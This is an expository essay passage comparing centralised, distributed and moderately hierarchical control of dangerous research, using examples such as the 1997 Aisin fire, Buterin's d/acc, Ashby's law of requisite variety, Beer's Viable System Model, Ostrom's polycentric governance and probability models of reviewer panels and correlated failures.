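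Early on Saturday 1 February 1997, a fire in Aisin's main plant at Kariya destroyed almost all the machinery that made the valves. The plant had been producing 32,500 a day. Nishiguchi and Beaudet interviewed managers at six of the companies the following month, and their *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (1997) puts the remaining stock at two or three days' worth, but Reitman reports that most Toyota plants had only enough for four hours. By Tuesday nearly the whole Toyota group had stopped making cars, and replacing the special machines would take months.

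Aisin asked other companies for help and sent them its drawings. About 70 firms took direct responsibility for making valves, and some 150 more supplied machines, tools and other support. Most had never made this part. Koritsu Sangyo, an Aisin supplier with 320 employees, completed the first prototype on Monday, ahead of Denso, which had 56,500. A workshop of six people made its own drills. Brother, which made sewing machines, spent about 500 hours of labour adapting a milling machine that could then produce only 40 valves a day.

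Hayek would have recognised the problem the firms faced. Aisin knew how to make valves on its own specialised machines, which had burned, but could not tell other firms how to make them on general-purpose ones. Each firm had to work that out with its own equipment. Denso's engineers solved one difficulty after another, and Aisin held meetings to pass on the solutions. But Taiho Kogyo, a bearing maker, rejected five of the six design changes Aisin proposed because they didn't suit its machines.

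Toyota's first plants reopened on Thursday 6 February. By the following Monday the group was making 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day, and a week later it reached the 15,500 it had originally planned. Toyota lost production of about 70,000 vehicles but later recovered most of it through overtime and extra shifts.

The sociologist Duncan Watts used this recovery to argue for decentralisation in general. His essay *Decentralized Intelligence* (Slate, 2004) appeared after the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 had recommended a single director for American intelligence. Watts calls the response to the fire "truly decentralized problem solving" and attributes it to informal ties that the firms had built over years of solving routine problems together. He thinks that adding control makes matters worse when an organisation has failed through lack of imagination or coordination.

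Watts makes the recovery sound faster and less directed than it was. He writes that production was in full swing within three days, but Reitman reports that the first 1,000 usable valves reached Toyota late on Wednesday, the fifth day. She also describes a war room at Toyota's headquarters and another at Aisin, where Toyota executives divided the work among the suppliers. Toyota sent more than 400 engineers to Aisin, and one Toyota manager compared the company's reaction to the American military's. Aisin remained a central checkpoint because it inspected every valve before sending it on.

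Nishiguchi and Beaudet stress that Toyota gave very few direct orders, but they describe its leadership as undisputed, present everywhere and often invisible. Toyota had spent years teaching its suppliers the same methods of solving problems. A firm that refused to help risked losing future business with the group, and the suppliers trusted that someone would pay them. Aisin did reimburse their expenses, and Toyota added payments of more than 15 billion yen. The firms decided for themselves how to make the valves, but they worked within a network headed by a powerful company, which is closer to a moderate hierarchy than to control without a leader.

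The fire was also an unusually easy failure to correct. Everyone knew at once what had failed, everyone was losing money until it was fixed, and the firms could send a bad valve back to the workshop. An escaped virus would have kept spreading while 70 firms tried different remedies. The case is therefore better evidence for letting many people repair a failure than for letting any of them approve a dangerous experiment.

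The experience also did not persuade Toyota to give up its single point of failure. Nishiguchi and Beaudet mention unconfirmed reports that Toyota would continue to rely almost entirely on Aisin for the valves, and one of Toyota's senior managers told Reitman that the fire had shown that the system worked. Some other sole suppliers were more cautious. Somic, which made all of Toyota's steering linkages, began changing its operations so that it could move production to another site after a disaster.

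### Defensive acceleration

A quick repair depends on having the right skills and tools before the disaster, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wants societies to build more of them. Ethereum is a network of computers that run shared programs without a central operator. Its users had to arrange a repair themselves after hackers exploited a fault in a program called The DAO and took about $60 million worth of Ethereum's currency. They had no higher authority to appeal to, so much of the community moved to a new version of the network in which the theft had not happened. Peterson and colleagues, who admire Ethereum, regard this as a terrible precedent because it allowed people to override the agreed rules afterwards. It is more encouraging for anyone who values error correction, though few disasters outside a computer can be reversed by changing the record.

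Buterin introduced his programme in *My techno-optimism* under the name "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) gives the full name as "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". He intended the programme partly as a reply to "effective accelerationism", an online movement that treats faster technological progress as the overriding goal. According to Big Think, Buterin holds that the direction of progress matters as much as its speed, because some technologies increase people's power faster than others can restrain it.

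"Differential" means choosing which technologies to speed up, and "defensive" means choosing those that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Bostrom has the same preference, and he and Buterin differ more over who should be in charge. Unchained quotes Buterin's complaint that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they use it wisely. A vaccine or an air filter protects people without anyone needing to watch them, so a society with good defences should need less policing.

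The difficulty is getting people to build defences when they have stronger incentives to do something else. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that d/acc works only if its followers keep building the right technologies and admiring others who do, possibly for centuries after its founders have died. Religions and democracies have lasted that long, but incentives often shape a culture more than its ideals do.

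Buterin has since paid more attention to power. In "Balance of power", published at the end of 2025, he describes the state, corporations and an uncontrolled civil society as forces that people both need and fear. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reports one of his remedies, which is to let people build products that work with a dominant company's own without its permission. He worries that know-how now spreads less easily to competitors, so leaders keep their lead for longer. ForkLog also mentions a developer's complaint that power within Ethereum gathers around Buterin himself. As at Toyota, a network that looks distributed on paper may have an informal centre.

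Vitalik Buterin's most recent statement on the subject came on 10 February 2026. OneKey's *Vitalik Revisited Ethereum × AI* (2026) summarises it as a case against "indiscriminate acceleration" and for decentralised AI that protects privacy.

### When one careless actor is enough

The main objection to distributed control is that one laboratory may go ahead even if ninety-nine others refuse. Buterin's approach suggests that a society can prepare well enough to keep one release from becoming a catastrophe. For example, suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others. Vaccination that halves transmission leaves an average of 1.5 new infections per case, and air filters that cut it by 40 per cent leave 1.8, so the outbreak grows with either measure alone. If the two work independently, together they leave 0.9, and the outbreak dies out without anyone having to find the careless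 laboratory first.

A country can protect itself this way even if its neighbours don't, because outbreaks from imported cases would also die out there. But the same two defences would fail against a virus with a starting number of six, since each case would still lead to 1.8 more on average. They would also fail if the vaccine took a year to make, or if someone had designed the virus to evade it. The number of possible attackers can also grow. Peterson and colleagues point out that Stuxnet was among the most sophisticated malicious programs ever written, but once others learned how it worked, much less skilled attackers could reuse it.

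Even these authors propose a very powerful system where defence is much harder than attack. Against atom-building weapons, they suggest an "active shield", a network of automatic devices that would watch one another and act immediately against any that malfunctioned. Its design would be open to everyone, and all parties would switch it on together, so that nobody had to trust a single institution. Once running, however, it would hold what they call an effective monopoly of force. Nobody would rule the shield, but that might make little difference to a person it wrongly identified as an attacker.

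The other problem with distributed control is that rival states would have to switch it on together. Engineers could probably design the machines involved well before anyone could build them, so rival states would all know what was coming. The first state able to build them might attack before the others caught up. Even a peaceful state might strike first for fear that another would. The Baruch Plan ran into a similar problem over who should give up an advantage first. Peterson and colleagues say they see no simple answer.

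Buterin, too, does not rule out some central power. Bitcoinist reports that he wants strong legal liability for harm from AI and, if that proves too weak, would consider a global "soft pause" button for industrial-scale computing hardware. Whoever controlled the button, whether one body or several that had to act together, could overrule every company that needed the hardware.

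## The case for a moderate hierarchy that corrects its errors

Buterin's pause button would add a central power to a system designed to work without one. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed central control of nuclear technology but left "nondangerous" work to individual countries. Advocates of a moderate hierarchy think any workable arrangement ends up mixing central and distributed control, so people should design the mixture deliberately. Much of their argument comes from cybernetics and begins with how much a single controller can handle.

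### Ashby's law

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby derived requisite variety from a simple game. A player called D, for disturbance, picks a row of a table. A second player, R, for regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. Ashby considers only tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so a regulator that always picks the same column gets a different outcome for every disturbance.

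Suppose that a laboratory building can be in 1,000 hazardous states, that a central inspectorate has ten possible responses, and that no response produces the same outcome in two different states. The inspectorate can then steer at most ten states to any particular outcome, one with each response. Whatever responses it chooses, the 1,000 states will lead to at least 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 different outcomes.

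Ashby calls the number of distinguishable states "variety" and usually measures it in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In base-10 logarithms the example gives 3 − 1 = 2, so at least 10², or 100, outcomes remain. More will remain if the responses are badly chosen or the inspectors don't know which state the building is in. A hundred outcomes may be acceptable if the neighbours could live with all of them.

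The rule against repeated outcomes often fails in practice because passive protection makes different disturbances end in the same way. A tortoise's shell does this for bites and blows, and a sealed cabinet does it for many kinds of spill. Ashby accounts for this buffering by subtracting another term. If each response gives the same result for five different hazards, the minimum in the example falls from 100 outcomes to 20. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that a popular version of the law, which says a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, leaves out buffering and is not true in general. A bacterium, for example, finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

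A ban on all work is an extreme case of repeated outcomes. If the inspectors close the building before anything has escaped, nearly all 1,000 states lead to the same outcome, an empty laboratory. Ashby's law therefore doesn't rule out a central authority preventing an escape with few responses. It is harder for the authority to prevent escapes while letting safe work continue.

### Dividing the hazard

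The task is much easier if the hazard comes in separate parts. Suppose the building has three laboratories and the airflow in each can be in ten states, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. If each laboratory has a safety officer with ten responses, the three officers can respond in 1,000 combined ways. The logarithm of the minimum number of outcomes is now 3 − 3 = 0, which means a single outcome. If each officer has the right response to every local fault, they can keep the whole building safe, and none of them has to recognise more than ten states.

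A central office could do equally well if it knew the state of all three laboratories and could send each its own instruction. The law concerns how many responses are available, regardless of where the people choosing them sit. When a central office does worse, the usual reason is poor communication, because it can't respond to differences it doesn't know about.

An exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. His ten signallers together can send him 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the ten million he would need. More signallers would not solve the problem, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

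Ashby concluded that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly called total, amounted to "just 1 man-power" as far as regulation went, though he added that this claim remained to be tested. A dictator can do more harm than one man acting alone, because millions may carry out a single order, and destruction requires little variety. But to keep a country's hospitals, railways and laboratories running, his subordinates must make most of the choices themselves or wait for him to make them.

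### When the parts interact

Now suppose the three laboratories share one exhaust fan. Air starts to flow the wrong way in the first laboratory, so its officer opens a valve to draw more air through the fan. That weakens the suction in the second laboratory, whose officer also opens a valve, and the third officer does the same. All three follow the correct procedure, but every laboratory ends up with too little suction.

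The officers can no longer treat their laboratories as separate. The right valve setting in one room depends on the other two, so each officer may need to tell apart 1,000 combinations instead of ten. Each officer's response also creates a new disturbance for the others.

The building could put a manager in charge of the fan. This would be simpler than putting one person in charge of every valve, which would bring back the problem of the general and his signallers. The manager would limit each laboratory to a third of the total airflow and decide who gets more in an emergency. As long as everyone keeps to the limit, the officers can again look after their own rooms, and the manager needs to watch only the total flow and the exceptions.

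The American social scientist Herbert Simon described the general pattern in *The architecture of complexity* (Simon, 1962). In a nearly decomposable system, the components of each part interact strongly with one another but only weakly with those of other parts. Over a short time, each part behaves almost independently. Over a longer time, the other parts affect it mainly through their combined behavior, just as the total demand on the fan affects each laboratory.

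Simon thought that complex systems tend to take this form because it helps them survive interruptions. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. The first must assemble a whole watch without stopping, or it falls to pieces. The second builds stable units of ten parts and then joins them, so an interruption destroys only the unit being assembled. If the chance of interruption is 1 per cent at each part, the first watchmaker finishes about one attempt in 23,000, and the second finishes nine units in ten.

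This is a good reason to build things in parts, so that an error in one part stays there, but it doesn't show that anyone has to command the parts. A higher level is needed because the parts share things, such as a fan, a budget or the air outside.

The philosopher Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, agrees that complex systems need hierarchy but thinks near-decomposability is "a little optimistic". Connections that cut across the levels are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict. Two laboratories on different continents may have almost nothing to do with each other for decades until an infected technician flies from one to the other. A hierarchy designed around everyday connections would miss this one, so someone at a higher level has to look for rare connections as well as manage the familiar ones.

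### Late reports

Distance from the work also costs time. Let x(t) measure how lax a regulator's rules are in month t, so that a positive number means too lax, a negative number too strict, and zero exactly right. Each month the regulator corrects a fraction k of the error in its latest report, which is d months old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−d)

Suppose the rules suddenly become 10 points too lax and the regulator corrects 80 per cent of the reported error each month, so k = 0.8. With an up-to-date report, the error falls to 2 after one month and 0.4 after two. If the report is one month old, the regulator overshoots, and the rules swing to 7.6 points too strict, then 5.5 too lax, then 3.8 too strict as the error gradually dies out. If the report is two months old, the swings grow, to 15.6 points too strict, then 21.5 too lax, then 32 too strict. The regulator overshoots because it keeps tightening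 in response to old reports of laxness after the rules have become strict enough.

A slow regulator can avoid this by reacting more gently. With a two-month delay, the error dies out if k is below about 0.62, but to avoid overshooting, the regulator can correct only about 15 per cent of the reported error each month. That may be tolerable for a rule about paperwork. But the error in this equation stays the same until someone corrects it, while a virus multiplies as the regulator waits, so correcting this slowly is useless against a virus.

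People close to a fault should therefore be able to act on it at once, and higher levels should handle what changes slowly enough for them to follow. But a quick response helps only if the person responding wants the right thing. A safety officer whose main goal is to protect the laboratory's next grant, for example, may respond to a fault by quickly hiding it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) count late and distorted reports among the ways in which people lose control, but they also require the goals of each part to fit sufficiently well with those of the whole and of the other parts. Ashby set this requirement aside, assuming throughout his book that somebody had already decided which outcomes were acceptable.

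### Beer's Viable System Model

The British management consultant Stafford Beer turned these ideas into a design for whole organisations in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and later books. He called it the Viable System Model, where "viable" means able to survive in a changing environment. It assigns an organisation's work to five numbered systems.

System 1 consists of the units that do the work, which in a national research institute would be its laboratories, each with its own manager. System 2 keeps the laboratories from disrupting one another, for instance through a timetable for the shared fan. System 3 runs the laboratories as a whole from day to day. It divides the money, sets safety requirements and holds the managers to them. System 4 watches for outside developments that could affect the institute's future work, such as a new technique that is about to make viruses easier to alter.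 System 5 decides the institute's purpose and settles disputes between System 3, which is responsible for keeping present operations running, and System 4, which proposes changes to them.

Beer added an audit channel, System 3*, through which System 3 bypasses the laboratory managers and inspects the work directly at irregular intervals. Managers have reasons to soften bad news, and even an honest summary leaves things out. An auditor who watches a technician put on protective clothing may learn things that the completed training forms don't show. The auditor gathers information but leaves orders to the managers, so that the technician doesn't have two bosses. For emergencies, Beer also wanted an alarm that could go straight from the bottom of the organisation to the top, without each level having to pass it on.

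Each laboratory contains the same five systems on a smaller scale, and the institute may itself be one unit of a health ministry. A higher level therefore deals mainly with what the level below can't settle.

The audit channel in this design serves management by helping System 3 find out what is happening in the laboratories, but it gives nobody the power to correct System 5. Beer used to tell a story about explaining the model to Salvador Allende, the president of Chile. When he reached System 5, he was about to say that it was the president, but Allende spoke first and said that it was the people.

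### Project Cybersyn

Beer was in Chile because Fernando Flores, an official at the state development agency, had asked him in 1971 to help manage the many companies that Allende's government was nationalising. The resulting project, Cybersyn, had four parts. A telex network carried messages between the companies and Santiago. A program called Cyberstride compared production figures with what statisticians expected and picked out unusual changes. Another program was meant to simulate the national economy, and officials were to discuss the information in an operations room with seven chairs and wall displays.

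Cybersyn's warning system was designed like a moderate hierarchy. When Cyberstride detected something unusual, the factory was to be told first and given a set time to fix it. The next level would be told only if the factory failed to do so. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, therefore considers Cybersyn important for its feedback, selective escalation and human decisions, not as proof that anyone could centrally optimise an economy.

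The project's best-known success came in October 1972, when lorry owners went on strike and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Officials used the telex network to locate fuel, food and working lorries, and to send the lorries where people most needed them. According to an often-repeated claim, about 200 lorries kept Santiago supplied while tens of thousands stood idle.

How much the network contributed is still disputed. The strike ended in November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet, and no one can separate the effect of the telexes from that of the political settlement. The strike also tested only the part of the design that let officials exchange messages quickly and act on them. They didn't rely on Cyberstride's warnings or on the operations room, which never got beyond a prototype. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone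 could see how it worked in ordinary years.

Beer wanted Cybersyn to give factories more freedom, while critics feared that it would let the government control workers more closely. The same equipment could have done either, because a telex line that carries a factory's requests for help can also carry a ministry's orders. A rule gave each factory time to correct its own errors, but the government could have changed that rule.

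### Ostrom's nested enterprises

Beer started from a single organisation with one purpose. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied places where many organisations govern the same people and none of them designed the whole. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), quotes the 1961 article by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren that introduced polycentric governance. They left open whether its independent centres work together as a system. One way the centres could do so is by turning to "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts". Polycentric governance therefore overlaps with moderate hierarchy. The main difference is that the centre of a merely decentralised state delegates authority and can take it back, whereas a polycentric unit has authority of its own.

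In the 1970s many American reformers wanted to merge the numerous small police departments around large cities, which they thought wasteful and chaotic. Ostrom and her colleagues tested this view in a study of 80 metropolitan areas. They rarely found more than one department providing the same service to the same citizens. Areas with many independent departments for direct services, such as patrols, produced more from the same resources. But for radio communications and crime laboratories, areas with only a few providers did better. The best size depended on the task, roughly as one would expect from near-decomposability, since a patrol deals with its own streets and many departments can share a laboratory.

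Efficiency is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, and even the lessons for policing are uncertain. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) says that Ostrom's findings supported community policing, but that later studies suggest it has generally been ineffective where police forces adopted it widely. It attributes this to strategic interaction among federal, state and local forces. If that is right, we need to know how the higher levels influence independent departments as well as how many departments there are.

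Ostrom found a similar advantage for local control in farming. In a database of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, those that farmers ran themselves generally grew more rice, shared water more fairly and stayed in better repair than those the government ran. An experiment in Colombia suggests how a rule imposed from outside can do harm. Villagers played a game in which they decided how much to take from a forest. In five villages they could talk to one another, and in five others a regulation set the best limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. The villagers under the regulation took more than those who could talk. The weakly enforced rule seems to have displaced cooperation that people might have offered freely.

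Ostrom compared many cases to find features that long-lasting systems shared. One was "nested enterprises", her term for governance in several layers when a local resource is closely connected to a larger system. Others were monitors who answer to the users, quick and cheap ways to settle conflicts, and penalties that start low and rise with repeated offences. Graduated penalties give a regulator a greater variety of responses than closing a laboratory or doing nothing. Two-thirds of the more than 100 studies that later tested her principles supported them. Decentralising is not enough by itself. Ostrom reports that stable forests could start to disappear when governments decentralised from above without keeping local officials and users informed.

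Her cases also differ from a bird-flu laboratory because farmers who ruin their own canal lose their own crops, and they can see the water falling. A laboratory's staff may lose less from an escape than the city around them, and nobody can see the danger building up. One of Ostrom's principles is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. For a virus that could cause a pandemic, that would include almost everyone, which is too many people for a local meeting.

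### A computer test of planning

Fernández Salguero presents and criticises a program that compares these arrangements in a way real governments can't, by running the same artificial economies under three systems. Each economy has 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. In the first system, a central planner observes demand with some error and calculates how much each sector should produce. In the second, a simulated market, firms decide this by responding to prices. The third, a "meta-market", works like the second but with more price smoothing and larger reserves. A separate part of the program scores the results on eleven kinds of failure, including unmet need, inequality, corruption and rights violations, and combines the scores into an overall loss under each of 25 weightings.

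The planner had the lowest loss in every economy. Its average loss in the ten main economies was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the meta-market, and the figures were almost the same in five further test economies. The program also searched for shocks that would make the planner do worse than the meta-market, and found none. However, in an economy short of capacity, the planner's loss reached 96 per cent of the meta-market's under the least favourable weighting. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, while the market left 78 per cent unmet.

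Most of this advantage may come from the rules of the simulation. The program assigns firms to sectors at random and never lets them move, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm, while the planner can produce in every sector. The planner has an explicit rule to protect essential supplies, and the market has no equivalent. The planner also can't violate anyone's rights, because the program sets its number of violations to zero. Four of the five types of test economy had already appeared among the main ones, and the search for damaging shocks took only 18 steps in each case. Fernández Salguero ran another 100 economies and the planner won in all of them, but he notes that more runs can't remove an advantage built into every run.

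The program's biggest limitation for this dispute is that it has no polycentric planner. Local information reaches the planner only as an average correction, and the regions have no budgets, make no decisions and can't appeal. Fernández Salguero says the program doesn't test polycentric planning in Ostrom's sense, and he proposes a version in which regional planners negotiate with one another and a central layer handles shared limits and flows between regions. That would be a fairer test of moderate hierarchy, though we would still learn little about an escaped virus from an economy short of fuel.

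### What "moderate" would have to mean

Almost any government could describe itself as a moderate hierarchy, so the term needs conditions that an outsider can check. The following six conditions draw on the arguments above and on Popper's demand that people be able to remove their rulers.

| Condition | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Reserved powers at the top | A public list names the decisions that belong to the top authority, and lower levels make all the others |
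| Local discretion | Laboratory staff can stop work without asking, and the top authority can't withdraw this power on its own |
| Independent audit | Auditors choose what to inspect, publish what they find, and don't depend on the body they inspect for money or jobs |
| A route round the superior | A technician can report a danger to someone outside the chain of command, who must answer by a fixed date |
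| Reversible decisions | Approvals expire unless someone renews them, a named official can halt the work, and applicants can appeal against a refusal |
| Removable leaders | Another body can dismiss the head of the top authority through a procedure that the head doesn't control |

The reserved powers should cover decisions whose effects cross local boundaries and decisions that nobody can undo. A laboratory can decide for itself whether to replace a torn glove. But a higher level should decide whether to publish a method for making bird flu spread between mammals, before anyone posts the paper, because the effects would cross local boundaries and nobody could undo them. Reserving irreversible decisions also helps with a weakness of the fifth condition, since some decisions can't be made reversible. Officials can at least divide a risky project into stages and require a new approval before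 the first irreversible step.

Local discretion needs a similar restriction. If each laboratory can go ahead with anything, the least careful one again sets the risk for everyone. It is much safer to give many people the right to stop work. A nervous technician will sometimes halt a harmless experiment, so researchers need a quick way to appeal.

Having these arrangements on paper proves little, so an outsider should also ask whether they have ever worked, for example whether auditors have forced a change the leadership opposed, or whether a technician who reported a danger still has a job. The third-party review in the American policy would count as independent only if the reviewers could reject a project the funding agency wanted without risking their own positions.

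Critics can object that the conditions leave "moderate" undefined. A top authority that reserved "all matters of public safety" would have a public list of its powers and still control everything. Records of actual decisions help, because they show how many cases the lower levels settled alone and how often the top overruled them. No particular share of decisions is the correct one to leave to the lower levels, though. Three laboratories with separate fans need less supervision than three that share one, and the right division changes when the technology does. Near-decomposability gives only a rough rule, which is to move a decision up when its effects keep spreading to other units and down when they don't. People will disagree about which level should decide what, and a moderate hierarchy has to let them revise the division.

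Several layers of oversight may also blur responsibility. If a laboratory committee, a ministry and an auditor all review an experiment, each may leave the real checking to the other two, as the Milstar developers did. The usual answer is to give every decision one named owner and to keep auditors from approving projects in advance, since they would later be judging their own work. This works well when one person made the mistake, but in the building with the shared fan, three officers each did their job properly and the air still flowed the wrong way. Responsibility there belongs to whoever should have managed the fan or, if no one was appointed, to the senior leaders who left the post empty.

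## When extra checks reduce risk and when they do not

Each layer of a moderate hierarchy adds another chance to catch a mistake, and distributed control relies on extra checks even more. But reviewers can also be wrong. Whether another check lowers the risk depends on how the group combines its reviewers' verdicts and how often those reviewers make the same mistake.

### Three reviewers

Suppose three people judge proposals like the bird-flu experiment. Each approves 10 per cent of dangerous proposals and refuses 10 per cent of safe ones, and one person's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely.

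If all three members must approve, a dangerous proposal gets through only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of the time. A safe proposal gets through only when all three are right, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, of the time, so the panel refuses the other 27.1 per cent. If one approval is enough, the panel approves 27.1 per cent of dangerous proposals and refuses 0.1 per cent of safe ones. If two approvals are enough, the panel errs when exactly two members are wrong (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 per cent) or when all three are (0.1 per cent), so it approves 2.8 per cent of dangerous proposals and refuses 2.8 per cent of safe ones.

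The same method works for larger panels.

| Rule | Dangerous proposals approved | Safe proposals refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three reviewers, any one may approve | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Five reviewers, three must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five reviewers, four must approve | 0.05% | 8.1% |

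Requiring two approvals out of three leads to fewer unsafe approvals and fewer refusals of safe proposals than relying on a single reviewer. Requiring four out of five also does better on both errors than requiring three out of three. More reviewers can therefore reduce both errors, but only if the approval rule loosens a little as the panel grows. A panel of ten that must be unanimous would refuse 65 per cent of safe proposals.

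The best rule also depends on what the panel is judging. If 100 proposals in 1,000 are dangerous, a panel of three that decides by majority will approve about 3 of them and refuse about 25 safe ones. A panel that must be unanimous will approve only about one dangerous proposal in every ten such batches, but it will refuse about 244 safe ones per batch. Switching to unanimity is worthwhile only if one false approval does more harm than 81 false refusals, which is likely for a virus that could kill millions but unlikely for a new brand of glove.

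### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared the two strict rules in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, several decision-makers can each approve a project alone, so a project that one refuses can still go to another.

Sah and Stiglitz use "hierarchy" and "polyarchy" to describe how verdicts combine, regardless of who can overrule whom. Five independent states that must all agree form a hierarchy, although no one has authority over them. A ministry that lets any of its five regional offices issue a licence runs a polyarchy, even if the minister can dismiss all five directors.

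With two reviewers, their comparison takes only a few steps. Let a be the chance that a reviewer approves a good project, and b the chance that a reviewer approves a bad one. Both reviewers approve a good project with probability a², and at least one does so with probability 2a − a². A polyarchy therefore approves an extra 2a(1 − a) of the good projects and an extra 2b(1 − b) of the bad ones. If a share g of the projects is good, each good project gains G and each bad one costs B, polyarchy does better when

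g × G × a(1 − a) > (1 − g) × B × b(1 − b)

If reviewers err 10 per cent of the time in either direction, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, so a(1 − a) and b(1 − b) are both 0.09 and cancel. Polyarchy is then better exactly when approving every project without review would do more good than harm. That may be true for an investor choosing among ordinary business ideas, who can lose only the stake on a bad one. It is not true for a regulator if one of the applications could start a pandemic.

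The result changes if the reviewers are already timid. Suppose they approve only 1 per cent of bad projects but also only 70 per cent of good ones. Then a(1 − a) is 0.21 and b(1 − b) is about 0.01, so a second veto is worth adding only if the total harm from the bad projects would be more than 21 times the total benefit from the good ones. Officials whom the public blames for accidents but never for lost discoveries may well be that timid, and giving more of them a veto mostly stops safe work.

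Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, then analysed committees, where the number of approvals required can range from one to all. They showed how the best committee size and level of consensus depend on the two errors and the cost of each evaluation. According to a later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, organisations that use a pure hierarchy or polyarchy usually have a better arrangement available. One example is a panel that requires four approvals out of five.

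Organisations are unlikely to eliminate error by adding reviewers, although it is possible in principle. The Moore-Shannon theorem, from engineering, shows that enough unreliable components, connected in the right way, can form a completely reliable system. Sah (1991) finds the theorem of little use for organisations because it requires infinitely many components, at infinite cost. The theorem also requires components to fail independently, which human reviewers seldom do.

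### The floor under unanimous approval

Common-cause failure spoils these figures. Suppose that 2 of the 10 percentage points in each reviewer's rate of false approval come from mistakes in the risk assessment that all three read. In 2 per cent of dangerous cases, then, all three are wrong together. In the other 98 per cent, they err independently, each about 8.2 per cent of the time, which brings each reviewer's total back to 10. A unanimous panel now approves

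0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

of the dangerous proposals, or about 2 per cent. That is 20 times the 0.1 per cent that independence promised.

Adding more reviewers would hardly help. It reduces only the risk from separate mistakes, which is already down to about 0.05 percentage points with three reviewers. A panel of ten, or of ten thousand, would still approve 2 per cent of dangerous proposals, because whatever misleads the first three misleads the rest. Each additional reviewer would also refuse some safe proposals for their own reasons. Halving the risk from shared mistakes is far more effective. If that risk is 1 percentage point instead of 2, three reviewers approve about 1.1 per cent of dangerous proposals, a rate that no number of reviewers could reach if it stayed at 2.

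To reduce the risk of a shared error, at least one reviewer has to work from something different, such as separate measurements or a different theory of how the virus spreads. Having reviewers from different employers is not enough if they all rely on the same report.

People easily assume that failures are independent because this is often true of equipment that wears out. Two air filters from different batches rarely clog in the same hour. But if the designer chose a filter too coarse for the virus, both let it through from the first day. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports work for NASA, distinguishes physical wear from design faults in this way. Even machinery can have a common weakness. In one air crash, a single pattern of vibration affected all three parts of a system triplicated for safety.

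### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of whether people who work separately make different mistakes comes from software. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. The method depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

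Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written by students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification, which had been cleared of ambiguities in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the task with one another. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

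Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of tests, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and in two of those tests eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together in about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

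Copying does not explain this, since the shared faults all involved programs from both universities. The programmers had made the same mistakes independently. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its figures. More than one remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Even the programmer with the most experience of such systems shared several faults with others.

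Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggest that testing may remove people's random slips but leave the misconceptions they share. If reviews of laboratory proposals work this way, a second reviewer is likely to miss the same errors that one careful reviewer missed.

The paper started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students said that the experiment measured only a casual classroom process. They thought the programs were too small and had been tested too little, and reported that identical faults were rare when their own teams followed stricter rules. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the Los Angeles group had counted faults without checking how often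 its programs failed together, which can happen even when their faults are different. Meanwhile, a group led by NASA had checked this in 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also concluded that the programs did not fail independently.

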